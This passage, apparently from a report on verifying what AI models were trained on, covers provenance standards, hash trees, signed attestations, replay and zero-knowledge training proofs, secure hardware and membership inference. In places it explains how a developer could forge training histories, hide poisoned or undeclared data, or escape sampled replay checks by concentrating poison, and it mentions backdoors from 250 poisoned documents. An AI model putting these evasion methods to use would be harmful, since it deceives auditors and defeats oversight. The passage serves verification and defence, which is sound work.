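| Bills of materials (CycloneDX, SPDX) | Models, datasets and code, with versions, hashes and licences | The software's developer, ideally with automatic tools | Established for ordinary software, much less so for AI |
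| Content credentials (C2PA) | Who or what made a file, with which tool, and later edits | The camera, editing program or AI image generator | Some cameras, Adobe's software and OpenAI's images |

Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, can hold the most explanation, such as why the data was collected and what it leaves out. But people have to write and read each one, which is impractical for a model trained on hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that assembles a shorter "Data Provenance Card" from a database. When someone merges two datasets, the tool can join their cards.

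According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote the first version of its data provenance standard, which appeared in July 2024. Pfizer, Mastercard and Walmart were among them. CMSWire reports that the standard has 22 fields that should accompany the dataset. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the basic entries, including a unique identifier, the issuer, the creation date, where the data was processed and stored, and what the licence permits.

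IBM, which had helped write the standards, tested them by having its own dataset developers and researchers fill in the fields while its ethics staff checked the answers. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that reviews of new datasets became faster, but gives no figures. IBM also changed its technology and procedures at the same time, so the standards may explain only part of the improvement.

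The test exposed a problem with the wording of one field. People had to state whether the data was anonymised, which they could not do accurately without knowing several legal definitions. IBM proposed asking for the name of the privacy tool instead, which an engineer can look up.

OASIS, a standards body, has since taken over the work. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft dated 7 May to public review until 12 June. The International Organization for Standardization's own data provenance standard, ISO/IEC 5181, is at the final draft stage, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). OASIS says that the Alliance's fields are now part of Hugging Face's model cards, the descriptions that accompany models there. That is not much evidence of adoption, because model cards already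 have a field for naming training datasets and most publishers leave it blank.

A bill of materials is an inventory of the parts in a piece of software. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have sections for models and datasets. A hospital could use these inventories to find every product that contains a model trained on a withdrawn dataset. Jewitt and colleagues say that both formats can represent the whole chain from dataset to application, but that nothing fills them in automatically. Tools that compile inventories for ordinary software look for lists of components in the code, and those lists do not include training data.

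Content credentials record the origin of individual files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, designed them chiefly for images, video and audio. A camera can sign each photograph it takes, and an editing program can add a signed note of each change. These credentials could help a developer recognise synthetic images. They are much less useful for a language model's training data, because most web text carries no credentials and converting a page to plain text would usually discard any it had.

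### Checking one document out of four

Anyone can edit an ordinary record after it is written. A developer can make changes detectable by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character fingerprint from a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint, or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

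If a developer hashes a whole dataset at once, an auditor needs all the data to check any part of it. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, lets the auditor check one part without the rest. The developer hashes each part separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

This example uses four documents with invented two-digit fingerprints: a hospital's dosing page (27), a journal article (64), a drug leaflet (38) and a textbook chapter (91). Joining two fingerprints here means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 27 + 7 × 64 = 529, which becomes 29. After the developer publishes the root, someone changes "5 mg" in the leaflet to "50 mg".

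| Fingerprint | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing page | 27 | 27 |
| Journal article | 64 | 64 |
| Drug leaflet | 38 | 83 |
| Textbook chapter | 91 | 91 |
| Page and article joined | 29 | 29 |
| Leaflet and chapter joined | 51 | 86 |
| Root | 44 | 89 |

The new root does not match the published one, so the data has changed. To find out where, the developer compares the two trees from the top down. The page and article still give 29, so the change must be in the other pair, where only the leaflet has a new fingerprint.

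Suppose an auditor wants to check that the original leaflet belongs to the dataset, but the textbook's publisher forbids the developer to share the chapter. The developer hands over the leaflet and two fingerprints, 91 for the chapter and 29 for the page and article combined. The auditor computes 38 from the leaflet, joins it with 91 to get 51, and joins 29 with 51 to get 44. That matches the published root, although the auditor has read only one of the four documents. The altered leaflet would have produced 89 and failed the check.

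The method scales well because each extra level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. Checking one document out of a million takes 20 additional fingerprints, and one out of a billion takes 30.

Real hash trees use a function such as SHA-256 at every step, since anyone could cheat the two-digit rule with a little arithmetic. Confidential documents also need a secret random number added to each one before hashing. Without it, someone who suspects that a particular chapter is in the dataset could check by hashing their own copy and comparing the result with the fingerprint they received.

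Someone who can replace the dataset may also be able to replace the root. To guard against this, the developer adds a *digital signature* to the root, using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an outsider without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for another dataset's root. The developer could still sign a second root later and claim it was the first, so it should also record the root in an independent, dated log.

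### Signed claims about a finished model

The same tools can link a finished model to a description of its training. An *attestation* is a signed statement that binds a claim, such as which dataset a developer used, to a particular file or model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that organizations require attestations before they let a model into their systems.

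The training claims cover the identity and version of each dataset, how the developer sampled from it, the training code, the supporting software, the main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. The developer puts these claims in a standard format called in-toto, adds the hash of the model file, and signs the statement through Sigstore, a public signing service. A hospital that downloads the model computes the hash of its own copy and compares it with the one in the statement. If the two differ, the statement describes a different file. Checking the file name would not be enough, because anyone can give a different model the same name.

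A second set of claims concerns how to use the model safely. It includes the file format, whether the download contains extra code, the results of malware scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as internet access. The developer supplies these claims as a CycloneDX bill of materials.

At the hospital, a program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate checks the signatures, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It records each decision. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signer's name, in a format that can run hidden commands when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signed version or convert the model to a safer format. If the hospital also opens the model in a sandbox and sees it contact an unknown server, the gate blocks it.

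The proposal is sensible but untested. Tan and colleagues plan experiments that would measure, among other things, how often the gate stops harmless models, but they report no results. This rate matters because few developers of public models name their training data. A hospital that insisted on the full set of claims would probably have to quarantine nearly all public models. Staff would then start granting exceptions, which would leave the gate protecting very little.

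The gate also does not inspect the training data. A developer who had unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents could sign an accurate list of its datasets and deliver it in a safe format, and the gate could let it through. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably reveal a subtle backdoor. Like Hu and colleagues, they recommend limiting every model's permissions.

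### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the record has not changed since signing and that the signer held a particular private key. It identifies an organization only if the customer can reliably tell whose key it is. If a thief has copied the key, the customer can't be sure that the organization signed the record.

A valid signature does not show that the signed record is true. Jewitt and colleagues recount that Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, although the rights holders had not agreed to this. If whoever attached that label had signed it, the signature would have passed every check. But the rights holders would have known whom to hold responsible, which is probably the best argument for signing records that nobody can independently confirm.

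A signature also doesn't show that the record is complete. In the example with four documents, the developer could have trained on a fifth and left it out of the tree. The root would still be 44, and each of the four declared documents would still pass. A customer can sometimes catch a large omission by comparing token counts, for instance if the listed datasets contain 12 trillion tokens but the developer says it trained on 15 trillion. Catching a few hundred undeclared documents requires evidence from the training run itself.

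## How a developer can prove what a model was trained on

Only the developer is present for the whole training run, so the developer has to collect evidence of what the model was trained on, in a form that someone who does not trust the developer can check. Repeating the training on the declared data and comparing the results would double the cost of training every model, and rounding differences would still keep the two sets of weights from matching exactly. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that repeat or examine only part of the run.

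### What a proof has to achieve

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem. A *prover*, usually the developer, claims to have trained a model on a certain dataset, and a *verifier*, such as a regulator or auditor, checks the claim. With high probability, the check must accept an honest claim and reject a false one, even if the prover has put a lot of work into the forgery.

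The check must also take far less computation than the training. If verifiers retrained every model, a government would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues admit that a check this light will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents, so they aim to catch larger differences. Yet in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor.

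### Proof of learning and its failures

An older method, *proof of learning*, was meant to settle who owns a model. Someone who steals a model gets the final weights but not the checkpoints saved during training, so the owner can produce them as evidence. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the second.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge such a history, and Choi and colleagues review them. A dishonest developer can claim that training began from random weights when the starting weights were already close to the finished model. It can add noise to documents or reorder them so that each update moves the weights in a direction it has chosen. It can also join the start of one training run to the end of another and hide the gap with fake checkpoints made by blending real ones.

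Proof of learning only had to withstand forgeries that take less computing than the original training. That is reasonable when the forger is a thief claiming to have trained a stolen model, because with more computing the thief could train a model instead. A developer that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to use more, so a proof of training data has to withstand any practical forgery.

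### A transcript that the verifier can test

Choi and colleagues propose a protocol in which the developer hands over a *training transcript*, consisting of the data in the order it was used for training, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is called a segment.

Training involves random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the documents, and software generates these from a number called a seed. The protocol requires the developer to calculate the seed s from the data:

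s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is a cryptographic hash, and ∘ means writing one fingerprint after another. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document gives a different seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different document order. The developer can no longer choose convenient starting weights. It also can't tailor documents to steer the training, because it must fix all of them before it knows what the weights will be when the model is trained on each one.

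The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the first checkpoint matches. It then tests whether the later checkpoints could have come from the declared data. This test relies on the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and then gradually loses that advantage. The *loss* on a document measures how badly the model predicts it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

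M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d.

The developer sets the held-out documents aside and never trains on them. Comparing d with them separates memorization of d from the model's general improvement. The verifier then calculates how much memorization rose over segment i, which ends at checkpoint Wᵢ:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the transcript places a drug leaflet in segment 7. At checkpoint 6, the average held-out loss is 3.00 and the loss on the leaflet is 3.10, so its memorization is −0.10. At checkpoint 7, the figures are 2.98 and 2.80, so its memorization is 0.18. The jump of 0.28 suggests that the model was trained on the leaflet in that segment. One document is weak evidence, but a large sample shows whether the jumps occur in the segments given in the transcript.

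The verifier can also use these jumps to make a rough estimate of the largest share of a segment of declared text that the developer could have skipped. The verifier finds the value that 10 per cent of held-out documents fall below. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10 per cent of its documents would fall below that value too. If only 2 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 20 per cent of the segment (2 ÷ 10).

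Finally, the verifier retrains segments that look suspicious because their documents show too little memorization, the held-out loss changes abruptly, or the weights move unusually far. It also retrains some randomly chosen segments, because a developer that cheated equally in every segment would leave no outliers. It then checks whether the gap between its own result and the reported checkpoint is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment, since rounding explains only a small gap.

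### What the tests caught and what they cost

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose maker, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. As expected, memorization of a text peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller. The table lists the deceptions they simulated with GPT-2.

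| Deception | Simulation | Memorization test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switch to a second run after checkpoint 9 | Traces of earlier segments stop abruptly | Weights jump at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints | Blend two real checkpoints | Expected peaks are missing | None needed |
| Skipping declared data | Leave out 5, 50 or 95 per cent | Detects all three levels | Retraining can confirm it |
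| Adding undeclared data | Add 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent code, to one segment | Finds nothing | Weights move unusually far, and retraining gives a different result |

The memorization test cannot detect added data because the verifier doesn't have the extra documents to test. Only retraining can confirm an addition, so the cost of retraining matters.

The new tests alone take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text (4 × 1 per cent × ⅓ ≈ 1.3 per cent). In the GPT-2 experiment, one segment was an eighteenth of the run, so retraining a segment would add 5.6 per cent. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation needed to retrain each segment but take more storage.

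Modest additions confined to a few segments can still escape detection. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also may not catch a developer that makes tiny direct edits to the weights, or one that reports a higher learning rate than it used to disguise a large change. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become training data and the developer cannot hash them in advance to derive the seed. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of training, so a large part of a modern model's training remains unproved.

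The protocol fails if the developer refuses to show its data, because the verifier needs the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a sealed-off cluster that both sides trust. The legal and security publication Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic took a step in this direction by demonstrating how several parties could inspect the same code. The developer must still agree to take part, but a program, unlike a human inspector, can examine secret data without keeping or passing on anything beyond the agreed result.

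### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to do the checking during the training run. The developer installs a program alongside its training software. This program records every update to the weights and immediately repeats a random sample of them.

Before each update, the program fingerprints the current weights and the optimizer state (running figures carried over from earlier updates). It also hashes the batch of text the model is about to train on. After the update, it fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state. It then uses a hash of the record so far to generate a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. In the main tests, 1 per cent of steps were replayed. Because the developer commits to its result before the number is generated, it cannot cheat only on the steps that won't be replayed.

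In a replay, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the outcome with the original. If the developer secretly trained on other text, the two outcomes differ. The program signs each record with a single-use key and includes a hash of the previous record, so nobody can later remove a step undetected.

The program fingerprints the weights at every step, so the method has to be fast. Liu and Sharma make a fingerprint they call a sketch by multiplying each of the model's weight matrices by a much narrower matrix of fixed random numbers, which reduces each row of weights to a few totals. Changing only a few weights within a row always alters at least one total. To leave the sketch unchanged, someone cheating has to adjust many weights at once so that the effects cancel out, which makes spot checks of individual weights more likely to find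 the change. The verifier later sketches the model it receives in the same way and looks for a match in the signed record.

The program also hashes every overlapping stretch of text of a set length. A hospital's auditor could use these hashes to check whether a medical exam question was in the training data. The memorization test cannot reliably confirm that a question was absent.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a 2-billion-weight model spread over two chips, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. When they swapped, added or removed training text evenly across the run, the system caught the change almost every time if the amount was at least what earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. It detected additions much better than the memorization test did, though Choi and colleagues had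 never relied on that test for additions.

Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the checking program, even though it runs on the developer's own machine. They disguise its code to make this difficult, and they tested it by giving an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record. The agent failed, but this is weak evidence about what a well-paid team could do in six months, and they did not commission a professional security audit. The verifier must also count an abandoned run as a failure, or the developer could repeat the training until no bad step was replayed. Because the record begins with the starting weights, a company that fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean text could still get a valid record.

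### How many undeclared steps escape

Replaying a sample of steps is much more likely to catch cheating spread over many steps than cheating confined to a few. If the program replays 1 per cent of steps at random, and a replay always exposes a bad step, the chance of missing all k bad steps is 0.99ᵏ. The table compares this with a replay rate of 10 per cent.

| Steps with undeclared data | Chance of escape, 1 per cent replayed | Chance of escape, 10 per cent replayed |
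|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 10 | 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 250 | 8 per cent | Practically zero |

An attacker who put one poisoned document in each of 250 steps would therefore escape about one time in twelve. But an attacker who put all 250 in a single step would escape 99 per cent of the time. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues held about 420,000 tokens, which would fit in one 491,520-token step of Choi's GPT-2 training. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents, so their results may not apply to poison concentrated in one step, which might fade during later training. Still, to be 95 per cent sure of catching any single bad step, a verifier would have to replay 95 per cent of the run.

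The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker than 0.99ᵏ. The simple formula holds when a bad step changes the optimizer state, because a replay compares that state in full. Secretly training on extra text with a common method such as AdamW normally does change it. But the general proof also has to cover a cheat that edits only the weights and hides the edit from the sketch. A replay then compares just one randomly chosen weight, and catches the cheat only if that weight is among those edited. The general bound on the chance of escape is roughly

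(1 − 0.01 × g ÷ N)ᵏ,

where N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number that a hidden edit must touch. If g were 2,000 in a model with 2 billion weights, the proof would guarantee only a 0.00025 per cent chance of catching 250 such edits.

Useful edits of this kind seem hard to make in practice. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behaviour on chosen text while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch detected every meaningful change. The system therefore probably performs far better than its general guarantee, but the evidence comes from its designers' own attacks on a small model.

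### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle close both gaps, because it can cover every step and lets the verifier check a calculation without seeing the data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for training, in which the developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a dataset it has committed to, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset.

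The developer first publishes hashes of the data and the starting weights. Software then translates the training into a long list of equations, each of which holds only if one small operation, such as a multiplication, is correct. It also computes a short proof that they all hold. A verifier can check the proof quickly, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. If the proof covers the whole run, training on even one undeclared document would make it fail.

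The developer may still have to give away some secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs usually reveal the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which calculation the proof is about.

The main obstacle is speed. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Liu and Sharma quote its speed as under a second per update for 10 million weights. The other figures in the table come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

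| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a finished model | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One pass of text through a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| zkDL | One training update | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |

These systems ran different tasks, so their times can't be compared fairly. VeriLoRA is the most relevant to an institution that adapts an existing model. At 250 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take nearly three days on one chip, which a bank or hospital might accept. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point, because it changes only a small add-on to the model. But such a proof covers only the fine-tuning, not the trillions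 of tokens used to train the base model.

A developer can also prove less than the full training calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that the developer limited each training example's influence and added the declared amount of noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. Another type of proof shows that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks, and the computation it requires does not grow with the number of training steps. Neither type gives the auditor a list of all the training data.

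### Whether the largest models are within reach

Peigné and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification can work even for the largest pretraining runs. An earlier estimate was that it would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training, but their design would slow training by 2 to 10 per cent. They think a working prototype is possible in about three years.

Most of the saving comes from proving only a sample of the computation. During training, the developer publishes hashes of the intermediate results in every layer of the network, while an independent device records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer reruns it on ordinary chips. The proof then covers only 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each large matrix multiplication. If 1 per cent of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power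 of 4,605, or about 1 in 10²⁰. The design would also prove the rounded arithmetic that chips actually perform, whereas existing systems prove a calculation in exact arithmetic that only approximates it.

Even so, proving one full step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about 2.6 × 10¹³ equations. Peigné and colleagues assume that 1,024 chips can together handle about 10⁹ equations a second, or roughly seven hours per step. Proving 1 per cent of the steps in a run of a million would take those chips about eight years. An auditor can save time by challenging a single part of a step, and Peigné and colleagues estimate that a mixture of challenges would use a fraction of a per cent of the training budget in total. But as with Training Witnesses, the fewer steps the auditor checks, the more easily a small addition can go unnoticed.

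Much of the design is also unbuilt. Peigné and colleagues say that the target values in their comparison with existing systems are "not yet measured", and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest involves the backward half of training, where the software works out how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this step using real chip arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

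The design also needs training to be exactly repeatable. Meeting this requirement slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, but under one common way of dividing a large model among chips, the settings that make training repeatable currently cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The first version does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as several of today's largest models do.

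The "possible" in the paper's title therefore means that there is no apparent fundamental barrier. The systems built so far prove only single steps of fine-tuning, or updates to much smaller models. A regulator could reasonably fund the research, but shouldn't yet write a rule that assumes it will succeed.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware avoids most of this extra computation, but the verifier has to trust a chip. The chip does the calculation once, in the ordinary way, without having to prove each multiplication. It does this in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program it loads there and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program is training software that hashes its data as it reads, the signed report can link the finished model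 to both the software and the dataset.

The verifier then depends on the manufacturer's design and on the secrecy of the key. A hospital might accept that, but rival governments checking each other's AI projects probably would not. Peigné and colleagues note that a handful of companies control the relevant chips, and estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install. Their own design would need to record the traffic between chips inside one machine, and they say Nvidia's current secure mode lacks the interface and the speed to do this.

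Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of parts that everyone has to trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording hashes of all information entering or leaving a data centre. Any extra dataset a developer brought in would then leave a trace, unless it was already inside when recording began. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, would use similar recordings and then repeat randomly chosen calculations on several different kinds of trusted computer, cut off from any network. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. That order of preference seems right given present speeds, but the paper's approach requires new equipment and the developer's consent.

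### Declared data can still be bad

Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the data it declared. Medical articles with outdated doses could pass every check, and so could poisoned web pages the developer collected unknowingly.

Some schemes can prove a little more about the content. Peigné and colleagues propose one that would let a developer prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags less than a set share of the data. This would help against obvious problems such as abusive text, but not against poison written in ordinary prose or against number lists that carry one model's traits to another, unless someone first built a classifier that recognises them.

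Proof of what a model was trained on is more useful once an auditor knows what to look for. If a journal retracts an article, an auditor can search a Training Witnesses record for the article's text and find which updates used it, and the developer can retrain from an earlier checkpoint. The record cannot be used to predict which articles in the archive will be retracted next.

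## How outsiders test a finished model for its training data

An outsider can test a finished model even if the developer keeps its training records private. A publisher may suspect that the developer copied its medical textbooks, and a hospital may want to know whether the exam questions on which a model scored well were in its training data. The basic tool is *membership inference*, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works poorly on single texts, so researchers have tried to pool many texts or to use random choices made before or during training.

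### The loss score

A model tends to have a lower loss on a text after training on it, so the simplest test counts a text as training data if the loss falls below a threshold. But a consent form full of stock phrases is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. The memorization tests by Choi and colleagues deal with this by comparing checkpoints. An outsider doesn't have those, so they have to compare the model's loss on the text with its loss on similar texts that the developer cannot have used.

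Researchers grade such tests by their AUC. This is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Early tests appeared to do well, with AUCs of around 0.8 (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*), but the texts they compared differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia material from before 2017 as training text and material from 2023 onwards as unseen text. A test can classify an article about a February 2023 referendum as unseen from its subject alone, without detecting any trace of training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues,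 2024) cites several studies in which the tests largely stopped working once researchers removed such differences.

### What happens when the texts match

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared training texts with unseen ones much more carefully. They used OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They covered nine kinds of text, including web pages, code and academic papers. For each kind, they took unseen texts from the same source as the training data and discarded any that shared a fifth or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. They then picked training texts that matched the unseen ones in vocabulary and length, and where possible in date and quality. To check the match, they tested whether a classifier could separate the two groups by word counts alone, and it did no better than chance.

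On these texts, the best of 18 tests reached an average AUC of only 0.68, and the 15 that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. Zlib, one of the two tests that tied for best, is among the oldest and simplest. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text, which partly corrects for stock phrases. The tests worked slightly better on larger models, but the gains had nearly stopped by 32 billion weights.

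Mathematics problems written for training or testing models were an exception. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the better tests averaged 0.88, compared with 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics. Outsiders may therefore find it easier to detect training on test questions than training on a publisher's articles. Shi and colleagues did not try medical exam questions, so it is unclear whether this would help the hospital.

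When the team stopped matching the texts, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On web mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss test rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A tester with badly matched texts therefore cannot tell whether the result is too high or too low.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced LiRA, a test that takes more computation but may be more accurate. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model's loss on the text resembles. To evaluate LiRA, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models per test. When they trained each model for one pass through the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. A model trained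 on about a seventh of the recommended amount reached 0.75. In one experiment, LiRA ranked a pool of about 14 million texts, half of which were training data. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be training data, 287 were not.

The verdict on a text could also change when the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order. Repeated training on the same data made detection easier, and ten passes raised the AUC for one model to about 0.80. An outsider could hardly run LiRA on a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models on similar data. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what tests that need less computation could achieve in the same setting.

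### Why a low loss is not proof

The AUC is an average, but an accused developer cares more about how often a test wrongly flags text that wasn't in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue for counting how many training texts a test finds when it wrongly flags at most about one in a thousand unseen texts. Most earlier tests did badly by this standard.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no test of this kind, present or future, can prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. Such proof requires knowing the test's false-positive rate, which is the probability that it would flag the text if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure that rate, the tester would have to remove the text, retrain the model many times and count the false alarms. But the tester doesn't have the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

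The false-positive rate for one text can differ from the rate of false alarms on other unseen texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that, purely by luck, has a low loss in half of all training runs that leave it out, while every comparison text always has a high loss. Counting false alarms on the comparison texts would give a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for that text is 50 per cent.

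Matching the articles more closely by date helps only a little. A tester could compare articles from the month before a model's cutoff date with articles from the month after, since style and subject barely change in that time. But this doesn't show whether older articles were in the training data, and the stated cutoff may be inexact. The developer may also have last copied the website a year before the cutoff, in which case the data could include thousands of older articles but none of the tested ones.

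Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to show how a test can mislead when other people write about a published text. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a model assigns the book a higher probability with the name Harry Potter than with Leo Osborne, it seems to have trained on the book. But a developer who had removed every copy of the book would get the same result, because the web is full of reviews and fan writing about Harry Potter. A drug leaflet that pharmacies and patient groups quote would raise the same difficulty. Rezaei and Liu (2022, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*) found that tests often wrongly identify texts that closely resemble a training text as training data. They showed how an accused developer could use such errors to discredit an auditor in front of a judge.

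The argument seems right about proof in court. It matters less to a regulator that can demand a developer's records, because a suspicious loss may be reason enough to ask for them.

### Testing a whole collection

*Dataset inference*, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models, tests whether a developer trained a model on a collection of texts by pooling results from many of them. The collection's owner compares the model's losses on published texts with its losses on similar texts kept private, such as drafts.

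Averaging over many texts can reveal a difference too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose training on a text lowers the model's loss on it by 0.02 on average, while losses vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 published and 10,000 private texts, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.007. The difference of 0.02 is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

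Training may not explain the difference either, because finished articles are usually more polished than drafts. A publisher could fix this by withholding randomly chosen finished articles, but other websites would still quote the ones it published. The withheld articles must also stay secret. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that someone who obtains them can avoid detection by training on them too.

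### Markers planted before publication

An owner who acts before publishing can get a false-positive rate that holds up. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random string to each page, for instance in hidden code that only a crawler would read. The owner later calculates the model's loss on the real marker and on other strings that the random draw could have produced. If the model never trained on the marker, the real one is no more likely to have the lowest loss than any other. With N equally likely markers, the chance that the real one is among the k lowest is at most

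k ÷ N.

If the real marker ranks among the ten lowest of 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 1 per cent. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because the owner drew the marker at random. However, the draw must be truly random, and the marker must be meaningless enough that nobody has a reason to repeat it elsewhere.

This limit applies only to false accusations, and the test can still miss real copying. Software that keeps only a page's visible text would discard a hidden marker, and a model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data. The method also cannot test for articles that the developer copied before they were marked. Still, marking new material takes a publisher little effort.

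*Watermarking* spreads the marker through the wording. A secret key splits the vocabulary into two lists, and the software generating the text slightly favours words from one list. A model trained on enough of this text does the same. Zhang and colleagues cite research that could detect this bias when as little as 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. In a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, 5 per cent is 750 billion, far more than any publisher owns, so the method suits fine-tuning data better.

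Zhang and colleagues also accept one form of evidence that needs no preparation, which is getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence because so many other continuations are possible. Failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest to extract of the training texts LiRA had correctly identified in its top 1,000 would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

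### Limiting the false names on a list

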